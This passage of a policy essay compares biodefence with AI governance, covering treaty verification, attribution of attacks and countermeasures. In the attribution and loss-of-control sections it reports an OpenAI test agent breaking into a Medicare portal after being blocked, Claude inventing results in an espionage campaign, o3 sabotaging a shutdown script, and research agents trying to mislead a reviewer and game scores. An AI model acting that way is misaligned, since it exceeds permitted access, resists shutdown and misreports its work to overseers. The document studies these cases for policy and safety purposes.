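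The remaining claim is that a safety test was genuine. A government that tests another's model needs to know that it is testing the model that people will use, and the owner needs to know that the testers won't steal it. Chips with protected areas of memory can run only a program that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. This would prove that the right model was tested, but not that the test was any good, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

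*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines similar ideas into six layers of verification for rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so a government that defeats one still has to defeat the others.

| Layer | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | That a chip ran the declared work, from records the chip keeps | Governments may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
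| Devices that monitor data passing between chips | That the traffic matches the declared work | Both sides would have to design and vet the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | That the declared work adds up to all the work the site did | It needs secure computers on which to repeat samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | That someone on the staff knows of a violation | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
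| Interviews with staff | That people's accounts conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Signs of any violation, including secret sites | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The three technical layers could provide evidence that a government has complied, while the three that rely on people mostly provide evidence of violations. If nobody comes forward, there may have been nothing to report, or the people who knew may have been loyal or afraid. Those three layers could also fail together, because a project with a few carefully chosen staff would be harder for all of them to expose.

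Biology has no good equivalent of the technical layers. An inspector cannot repeat last year's work in a fermenter to check what it contained, and a laboratory can clean the vessel between visits. But training is a calculation, so an inspector who has the data, the code and some saved intermediate versions of the model can repeat part of it and check whether the result is nearly the same. If secure computers did the comparison, the inspector would not need to see the model.

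Inspectors could then learn whether a rival had kept to a limit without learning much else, which would answer the objection about secrets that helped to end the BWC talks. The negotiators in 2001 had no way to check a laboratory without looking inside it, so the BWC's failure is weaker evidence against AI verification than it first appears.

Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, expect that governments could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of development, but they think one kind of device, which would sit beside a chip and monitor it, could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. Until such devices are ready, governments would have to allow physical access instead, which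 the Americans refused to do in 2001. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that troubled the BWC.

### "Insiders will expose it"

A skeptic might say that this equipment matters little, because people exposed the biological programmes. Pasechnik and Alibek revealed far more than any satellite, and after Kamel fled, Iraq admitted to its weapons. If people would also expose hidden training runs, governments should spend less on sensors and more on protecting whistleblowers.

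This is a strong objection. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and people can explain purpose, which sensors can't. Baker and colleagues also consider the layers that rely on people the closest to ready. But historically, insiders were less useful than the objection suggests. Iraq admitted five weeks before Kamel left that it had produced biological agents, because inspectors had found the gap in its import records. Pasechnik did not defect until more than 14 years after the BWC took effect.

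As a crude illustration, suppose that 20,000 people worked in the Soviet programme during the 15 years before he defected. That is 300,000 person-years for one defection by a senior scientist. A year-long secret AI project with 500 staff would involve 500 person-years, so at the Soviet rate the chance of a similar defection would be about 1 in 600. Many Soviet staff knew only their own part of the work. If only a tenth of them understood its purpose, while all 500 people on the AI project did, the chance would be about 1 in 60.

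Employees of an American AI company can travel, change jobs and telephone a journalist, so the chance of a whistleblower is surely much higher than it was in the Soviet programme. A state project under military secrecy would be closer to the Soviet case. Pasechnik exposed the Soviet programme while it was still running, so exposure could help to end it. But a training run on 100,000 chips takes about a month, so a whistleblower who comes forward a year later reveals a model that already exists.

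Insiders can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion, an Iraqi engineer in Germany, known to American intelligence as Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US Secretary of State presented the claim to the Security Council, and the engineer later admitted making it up. Kamel, by contrast, had correctly told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but nobody could confirm it.

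Whether an informant helped or did harm often depended on whether someone could check their claims. Kamel's flight produced documents because inspectors were already in Iraq to collect them. When Curveball told his story, inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. A report of a secret data centre would be much more useful if satellites could examine the address and a register showed which chips were missing. Governments therefore have a reason to build sensors even if they expect the first warning to come from a person.

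There may also be fewer people who could give that warning if AI systems come to do much of the intellectual work. Scher and Thiergart consider this possibility and suggest training AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government running a secret project would also have strong reason to train its own systems not to refuse.

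## Detecting use and finding who is responsible

Inspectors try to find a forbidden programme before it hurts anyone. If they fail, investigators have to find out whether anything harmful happened, whether it was deliberate, and who was responsible. They also need evidence that will convince people who have no reason to trust them. Attribution is complete only when the findings are good enough to support a response, such as a prosecution or sanctions.

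An investigation can fail at any stage. People with food poisoning know they are ill but may not suspect an attack, and an organisation may never notice that someone has copied its files.

### A poisoning that looked like bad hygiene

In September 1984, people in the small town of The Dalles, Oregon, began to fall ill with salmonella after eating in local restaurants. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby, had contaminated the food. They wanted to keep other residents from voting in that November's county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports 751 cases, in one wave that began on 9 September and a much larger one that began ten days later. Nobody died. Investigators traced most of the infections to 10 of the town's 36 restaurants.

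Health officials recognised the outbreak quickly. The bacteria from every restaurant had the same genetic profile, which suggested a single origin, but the contaminated food differed between restaurants. A bad delivery from a shared supplier would probably have contaminated the same food everywhere.

Officials nevertheless blamed the outbreak on infected restaurant workers and poor hygiene. Many workers had fallen ill, nobody had claimed responsibility, and the investigators knew of no similar attack. Some residents suspected the commune, and a local congressman accused it in a speech in February 1985, but they had no proof.

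In September 1985, Rajneesh fell out with some of his senior aides and publicly accused them of the poisoning. His accusation led police to search the commune, where they found a sample in the laboratory that matched the outbreak strain. Two of the aides went to prison.

It therefore took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate, and a quarrel inside the group did more to reveal it than the original investigation. The genetic profile became evidence of guilt only when police had something to compare it with. If the group's members had stayed loyal, the outbreak might still be recorded as the result of poor hygiene. Few biological attacks are known, but that count leaves out any that nobody recognised.

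### The anthrax letters

Investigators of the 2001 anthrax attacks learned almost at once that they were dealing with a crime. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people in the United States developed anthrax between 4 October and 20 November, and five died. Public health officials began the investigation, but the FBI soon took over because people had found letters containing the bacteria, which showed that the release was deliberate.

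Finding the sender was much harder. The FBI's task force spent seven years and more than 600,000 work hours on the case and interviewed thousands of witnesses on six continents, according to KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011).

Part of that work was genetic. Scientists found a few distinctive variants among the bacteria in the letters. The FBI then collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain and looked for the same variants. Investigators traced the matching samples to one flask at an Army research institute in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the scientist who oversaw the flask, killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and said he had acted alone.

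No jury ever tested that conclusion. The closest thing to an outside test was a review by the National Research Council, an independent scientific body that the FBI had asked in 2008 to examine its methods. The reviewers agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly, but they found the link to the flask weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same variants might have arisen separately elsewhere. The National Academies announced the main finding under the title *Science alone does not establish source of anthrax used in 2001 mailings*.

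The reviewers did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and prosecutors also had evidence about his behaviour and his late hours in the laboratory. Even a certain match would have led only to a flask, which more than 100 people could have used. The FBI depended on laboratories to prepare and send their own samples, so possible suspects supplied some of the evidence. AI investigations often have the same problem, because the company whose model caused the harm usually holds the records.

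### COVID-19

COVID-19 has killed millions of people since late 2019, and investigators still disagree about where it came from. The main dispute is whether the virus passed to people from animals, perhaps through the wildlife trade in Wuhan, or escaped during research. Few investigators think anyone released it on purpose.

In June 2025, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin for Covid-19. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided some of the information it requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety at Wuhan's laboratories. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

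The scale of the harm did not make the cause easier to find. The best evidence is in a country whose government has reason to avoid blame, and some of it may no longer exist. Outsiders faced a similar obstacle after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, until a new government let them in.

The dispute over COVID-19's origin is a warning for any AI agreement that relies on punishing violations afterwards. If a state can refuse access to the evidence, other governments may have to decide how to respond while honest experts still disagree about what happened.

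### Recognising a laboratory by its DNA designs

Engineered DNA can also hold clues to who made it. Genetic engineers can often reach the same result in several ways, and their training, habits and available materials influence which they choose. Nielsen and Voigt (2018) point out in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* that a combination of choices can be distinctive even when each choice is common.

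Researchers can train a machine learning model to detect such combinations. They give it DNA sequences labelled with the laboratories that made them, and adjust it until it predicts the labels well. They then test it on other sequences without giving it the labels, and it ranks the laboratories from most to least likely to have made each one. Nielsen and Voigt's model ranked the right laboratory first 48 per cent of the time.

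Using a larger collection of sequences, Alley, Turpin and colleagues raised this to 70 per cent in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020). Some of the same researchers then helped organise a public competition, in which nearly 300 teams submitted predictions. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

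| Model | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt, 2018 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues, 2020 | 70% | 85% |
| Winning team in the competition | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Average of the four prizewinning models | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The competition used 81,833 plasmids, small loops of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into cells. With 1,314 possible answers, a random guess would have been right less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

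Investigators can also use these models to rule laboratories out. The winning team's model needed a list of only 11 candidates to include the right one 95 per cent of the time. To reach 99 per cent, even the average of the four prizewinning models needed 177. That would still exclude more than 85 per cent of the possible answers, but investigators would have a long list left to check by other means.

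These results come from favourable conditions. The sequences were in Addgene, a public repository where laboratories openly share their work, so nobody had tried to hide where a design came from. Crook and colleagues call this a highly simplified version of the problem. They also had to pool every laboratory with fewer than ten plasmids into a single category, which covered about two-thirds of the 3,751 laboratories but only 7.5 per cent of the sequences. A secret laboratory that had never published anything would also lack its own category.

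The models' stated confidence was often misleading too. For three of the four prizewinning models, the stated probability of being right differed from the actual success rate by an average of 23.5 percentage points. An investigator could use such a model to decide where to look first, but a court should not treat the model's stated probability as the probability of guilt.

The method also works only on engineered DNA. Neither the Oregon bacteria nor the anthrax in the letters was genetically engineered, so no model of this kind would have helped in those cases. If many laboratories come to rely on the same AI design tools, a sequence may reveal more about the tool than about the person who used it.

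### A person, a developer or a model

With AI, investigators may want to know which model took a harmful action, which company built or operated it, and which person gave it instructions. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, because a criminal can use someone else's account, a company can build its product on another company's model, and an AI agent can do something nobody asked it to do.

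Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much a developer can learn from its own records. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it traced the activity, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The report says the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

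Anthropic could be sure which model the attackers had used because the requests passed through its own systems. It could also link activity against separate targets, while each victim would have seen only the part that affected it.

Who was responsible is less certain. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state, but does not publish its evidence. Companies often withhold such evidence to protect their investigative methods, and Anthropic may well be right. But a government would need more than a company's statement to justify sanctions.

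Unlike a hospital's samples, logs also contain the model's own false claims. Claude often exaggerated its success during the campaign and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Investigators can therefore treat a model's account of a break-in as a lead, but they have to check it against the victim's systems.

Even so, developers keep finding cases this way. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 for a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

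### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the public spent on certain medicines in Victoria, Australia. The agent was part of an internal test and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information, the agent broke in and read internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

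Nobody at the Australian agency that runs the portal noticed the intrusion. OpenAI, which was in effect the attacker, found it in a later review of its agents' actions across billions of test and training runs.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They took the portal offline that evening, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

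| | GTG-1002 | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Anthropic gives no starting date | 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States) |
| Developer discovers it | Mid-September 2025 | By 12 August 2026 |
| Developer tells those affected | During the ten-day investigation | 10 September 2026 |
| Public learns of it | 13 November 2025 | 24 September 2026 |

Australia therefore heard from OpenAI 83 days after the break-in, and at least 29 days after the company learned of it. OpenAI said it had needed time for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

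The developer's records also showed that the victim's first assessment was wrong. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the Australian government at first said the agents' contacts with three other public bodies, including Victoria's health department, looked "entirely normal". TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes a fuller account that OpenAI gave later, in which agents had also retrieved configuration details from a Victorian health reporting system and taken non-public information from a state database on fires.

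This was faster and more thorough than the Oregon investigation. OpenAI could search a record of what its agents had done months earlier, whereas health officials in 1984 could not see who had visited each restaurant. But Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI looked for it and chose to report it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently their choice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

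### Harm without a log

This advantage disappears with open-weight models, which people run on their own computers, so the developer has no log to search and no account to ban. Investigators still have whatever the victim's systems recorded, and perhaps a suspect's computer. The police in Oregon were in a similar position before Rajneesh spoke.

Even if investigators identify the open-weight model used in an attack, they learn little about who was responsible, because anyone can download it. The use of a Chinese model, for example, is hardly evidence that China was involved.

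Help with planning is harder still to detect. A break-in by an AI agent happens on computers, which may keep a record of the agent's actions. But if someone asks a chatbot for advice and then carries out an attack by hand, the damage may look the same as it would have without the advice. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Several days later, police, who already knew who he was, said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. They could not have learned this from the explosion itself.

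This affects what we can learn from the record of AI misuse. If nobody reports an attack planned with AI, there may have been none, or investigators may have had no reason to look for a conversation with a model. The developer of a closed model may be able to spot such a conversation before an attack, but would have to pick it out from a great many innocent ones. The Oregon case shows that even when hundreds of people are visibly ill, the absence of a recognised attack is weak evidence that none took place.

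### How likely identification has to be

Alley and colleagues argue that reliable attribution would deter misuse. A simple calculation shows when it could. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 15 from an attack, in any unit, and to lose 100 if investigators identify them and somebody imposes the penalty. With a probability p of that happening, the expected result is:

15 − 100p

The attacker breaks even at a 15 per cent chance of identification. At 10 per cent, the attacker expects to gain 5, so the penalty does not deter. At 30 per cent, the attacker expects to lose 15 and does better not to attack.

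Attribution therefore does not have to be certain, but p depends on every stage of the investigation. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that it was deliberate, identify the attacker, and prove it well enough for a penalty to follow. If each stage has a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the overall chance is 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent, and the attack is not worthwhile. At 60 per cent per stage, the overall chance falls to about 13 per cent, and the attack becomes worthwhile again. Modest weaknesses at every stage can therefore undo deterrence.

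Provider logs make it easier to notice an attack and trace it to an account, which is why closed models are easier to police than biological laboratories. Logs are less helpful for proving who was responsible, and they don't increase the penalty. A ban from Claude does little harm to a state-backed group. For example, if the group expects to lose at most 10 and gain 15, the attack is worthwhile even if the group is certain to be identified.

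The calculation also assumes that an attacker weighs the consequences and believes the investigators are competent. An attacker who expects to die, or who wants to cause mass death whatever the consequences, may not care about p. Governments usually do care, but they may expect their denials to succeed, as the Soviet Union's denials about Sverdlovsk did for years.

### Blaming the wrong party

In August 2002, the US attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, a "person of interest" in the investigation of the anthrax letters. Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters, but investigators focused much of their effort on him. He lost his job and was under suspicion for years, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

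Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because people who expect blame whatever they do have less reason to behave. Call w the chance that someone who does not attack gets the penalty anyway. Refraining now has an expected cost of 100w, so the penalty deters only if:

100(p − w) > 15

The penalty deters an attack if p is 30 per cent and there are no mistakes. If w is 20 per cent, the average penalty is 15 for attacking and 20 for refraining, so the penalty encourages an attack. Two rival governments that routinely suspect each other could come close to this.

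A mistaken accusation between states could lead to something far worse than a lawsuit. If the United States wrongly blamed China for an AI attack on the US power grid and retaliated, China would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. A government may prefer to wait for better evidence, but attackers who expect a long wait will be harder to deter. Outside investigators with access to a developer's records could shorten the wait. They could also check the developer's accusations when it has a commercial or political interest in making them.

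### When nobody meant it

The Medicare case is hard to classify by whether the harm was deliberate. The agent found a way around a refusal, so the intrusion was not a random malfunction. But the people at OpenAI had asked only for statistics, and there is no sign that any of them wanted it to break in. The alternatives are simpler in biology, where either a person released the germ on purpose, or it escaped by accident or spread naturally.

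Laws against hacking usually require that a person intended the unauthorised access. Investigators could establish which model entered the portal and which company ran it, and still find nobody who had that intent. Australian ministers said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. By November, nobody expected OpenAI to face a penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

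The government's review of the incident suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that it would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would only have to trace the act to a developer and show that its precautions were poor, not prove that anyone intended the harm. An authority can similarly hold a laboratory responsible for an accidental leak.

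The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Whether the offence helps could depend on its details. It has to deter the developer, because the threat of prison or a fine does not deter the agent. But the developer also holds the evidence, so a harsh penalty for every incident gives it a reason not to examine its own logs closely.

Suppose a company that hides an incident has a 10 per cent chance of exposure and would then pay 100. Hiding costs it 10 on average, so it has a financial reason to report only if reporting costs less than 10. If the chance of exposure rose to 30 per cent, reporting would be cheaper as long as the penalty for a reported incident was below 30. Australia plans to set a deadline for reports and is expected to give companies that meet it some protection from penalties. Independent access to the logs would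 let Australia offer less protection, because companies would be less likely to succeed in hiding incidents.

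## Medical countermeasures and defences against AI harm

Finding out who caused an attack can take years and doesn't help people who are already ill. Countermeasures reduce harm when prevention fails. Biology has many of them, but some people say AI has none.

### What biodefence consists of

Governments use much the same tools against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks. Through surveillance, officials check hospital reports, laboratory results and sewage for signs of an unusual disease so that they can act while there are still few cases. Diagnostic tests show who has the disease, which helps doctors choose a treatment and lets infected people know they should stay away from others. Vaccines prepare the immune system before exposure and, if enough people are immune, also slow the spread of a contagious disease. Treatments such as antibiotics and antivirals help people after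 exposure.

Masks and clean air keep germs out of people's lungs. An N95 mask filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles. In a room with well-mixed air, tripling the supply of clean air cuts the amount of an airborne germ that people inhale to roughly a third. Adding a perfectly fitting N95 would cut the dose to about a sixtieth (1/20 × 1/3). Real masks leak, and ventilation helps less when people talk face to face, but both work even when nobody knows which germ is in the air.

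### Project BioShield and the smallpox vaccine

Drug companies have little reason to develop a treatment for a disease that may never appear, because the treatment would have few buyers. The United States created Project BioShield in 2004 to address this by guaranteeing a government market for successful countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (Congressional Research Service, *Project BioShield*, 2007).

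Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the first ten years, but by 2011 it had taken back or redirected more than a quarter of that, according to the Congressional Research Service. It later authorised another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, has credited the programme with 23 products added to the national stockpile and 25 that regulators licensed or approved. An ASPR infographic gives a different total of 27 products bought.

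A company can fail to deliver a product even when it has a guaranteed buyer. BioShield's first big contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without receiving a dose.

The smallpox vaccine shows what a stockpile can do and what it costs to keep. In 2001, the United States had about 15 million doses, and within a decade it had enough for everyone in the country. It also bought about 20 million doses of a newer, safer vaccine that works against mpox, a related disease. Those doses expired, and the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses of it when mpox began to spread in the United States in May 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) had already raised the question of whether officials were planning properly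 for the long-term cost of maintaining the stockpile.

### COVID-19 and the 100 Days Mission

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer just over nine weeks later, and on 2 December, after 326 days, Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. Researchers moved this fast partly because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Trials and building up production took most of the 326 days.

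That was still too late for many people. Reported deaths worldwide rose from about 170,000 on day 100 to about 1.5 million on day 326. In 2021, the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

Progress has been poor. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, called readiness "increasingly fragile" in January 2026. Its *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) cites 2025 outbreaks of mpox, Ebola, measles and other diseases that exposed weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports that the 100-day target is out of reach in many areas because investment is falling and the work depends on a few funders. There were only six new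 diagnostic tests and one new treatment in the previous year's assessment, according to Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic*.

These are gaps in defences against diseases that doctors already know. Biodefence is therefore a less comfortable standard for AI than it first appears.

### A stable body to protect

Defenders in biology have a great advantage because the human body hardly changes. A vaccine that works in a trial of 30,000 people will work in most of the other eight billion, and later in their children. The smallpox virus also changed little, so doctors could use essentially the same kind of vaccine until they had eradicated the disease.

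New agents weaken this advantage, because a vaccine or a test has to match the germ as well as the body. Flu changes enough that manufacturers update the vaccine every year, and there is still no vaccine for HIV after more than 40 years of research. A stockpile built for known threats might be useless against an engineered virus. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner therefore suggests investing in medicines that work against many germs, such as a universal flu vaccine. Masks and clean air offer the broadest protection, since every airborne germ has to reach the lungs.

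Software differs on both counts, because companies alter their programs all the time and no two large organisations run quite the same combination. But programmers can redesign software to remove a flaw, which nobody can do with the human lung.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The main defence against cyber attack is to find and repair (patch) flaws before an attacker uses them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model for this purpose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about six weeks the model had found so many flaws that progress depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

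Patching has been slow. Anthropic's dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), showed that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The second pair of figures makes the programme look worse than it is. Many findings are unverified, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. But unverified findings also create work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidate flaws by October. The maintainers of curl, a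 widely used program for transferring data, looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

A patch then has to reach the organisations that use the software. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites a security vendor's estimate that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working fix inside a company. Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks, because a patch can break something else.

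Attackers are getting faster, but they use few of the flaws that AI finds. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI in the first half of 2026, or 1.3 per cent, about the usual rate. Where attacks did occur, the median time from publication to the first attack had fallen from 120 days to 80. A company that can tell which few flaws are dangerous in its own systems can therefore protect itself without fixing everything at once. The low rate may not last if attackers get models as good as the defenders'.

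### Copying a fix to every computer

Defence against AI harm might seem easier than biodefence because software costs almost nothing to copy. A factory takes months to make a billion doses of vaccine, but a company can send a patch around the world in minutes.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update all at once, and it crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The Spokesman-Review's *CrowdStrike blames global IT outage on bug in checking updates* describes the disruption to flights and hospitals, and experts' dismay that the company had not released the update gradually. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the machines and stopped when they failed, about 80,000 would have crashed. But gradual release is risky when an update closes a flaw that attackers are already using, because the machines still waiting for the update stay exposed.

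The same dilemma may explain a run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations. Microsoft's security release that month addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier. Experts and officials quoted in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) think hurried patching was probably a major factor. The evidence is mixed. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) notes that Microsoft blamed a software defect combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity, and that the Transportation Department blamed a router. But the director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to a patch.

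Software patches can be copied instantly, but they are slow to check because each company has to test them against its own mixture of programs. Vaccines are easier to check in this respect, since one set of trials can show that a vaccine is safe for most people. Instant copying helps most when a single company runs the whole system, as the developer of a closed AI model does.

### Biological misuse, fraud and persuasion

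If someone uses AI to cause an outbreak, the defences are the biological ones already described. A mask works equally well whether or not the attacker used AI. Spending on biodefence is therefore unusually good value, because it is useful even if the fear of AI misuse turns out to be exaggerated. The failings of the 100 Days Mission are also failings of AI safety policy, because they weaken the defence against AI-assisted outbreaks.

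The best defences against fraud do not require anyone to recognise a fake. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. A rule that staff must confirm large payments by calling a known number would work however convincing the imitation was. Like a mask, the rule blocks a route that many different attacks have to take.

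Authentication can also help with political deception. A camera or publisher can attach a digital signature to a picture, and anyone can then check that nobody has altered it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, list this as a possible defence for elections, along with public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI-generated material, and checks that a social media account belongs to a person. If these fail, impartial investigators can examine what happened, and in extreme cases a government can rerun the vote, as several countries have done for other reasons.

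Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and make no claim about how well they work. A signature shows only where a message came from, so it does little against an AI system that openly argues a misleading case. Heavy publicity about fakes can also help a dishonest politician dismiss a genuine recording. Defence against persuasion therefore depends mostly on courts, newspapers and election authorities that people already trust, and governments cannot stockpile that trust as they can vaccines.

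### Monitoring, shutdown and alignment research

For loss of control, the nearest equivalents of disease surveillance and treatment are monitoring an AI agent and shutting it down. The Hugging Face attack suggests that monitoring helps little unless someone acts on the alerts, and that shutdown can work if the developer still controls the hardware.

An AI agent also has to be unable to block its own shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned it that a script would switch off its computer before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the script even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but the result is a good reason to keep the off switch on a separate system.

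Alignment research tries to produce models that do not need to be stopped from causing harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour, received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

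The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 would score 0.5. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one test for each fault entirely secret from them. The best methods improved results on the secret tests for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

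These methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults the humans worked on. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

In an early trial on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is an encouraging sign that today's models can help align their successors, although the audit covered only the same ten faults.

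A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

More seriously, the method needs a fault that people can already measure, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked unattended for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than half an hour. The experiment therefore shows progress on known faults, and a dangerous loss of control might well come from an unknown one.

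### Whether AI has a vaccine

A software patch is like a vaccine in that people prepare it in advance to protect against a known threat. So is training that removes a known fault from a model, although it treats the source of the danger instead of the potential victim, much as vaccinating dogs protects people from rabies. The claim that AI lacks any vaccine is true in the sense that no single measure protects against AI harm in general. Biology has no such general protection either, since a smallpox vaccine does not protect anyone from anthrax.

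This protection is less durable than that of a good vaccine, because a new version of a program can bring new flaws and a new model needs new training and new tests. Protection may still accumulate, because if old programs contain a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could eventually remove most of them. People publicly disclosed more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, but Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the surge in patches has peaked. A few months of data cannot show whether defenders will run out of serious flaws to fix, and AI is also writing a great deal of new code that may contain flaws.

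### Using the lag before a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between changing what AI can do or who can get it, and adapting society to a capability that has already spread. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage. Against an attack on a power grid, adaptation might mean detecting intruders, using AI to repair flaws, and giving hospitals backup power.

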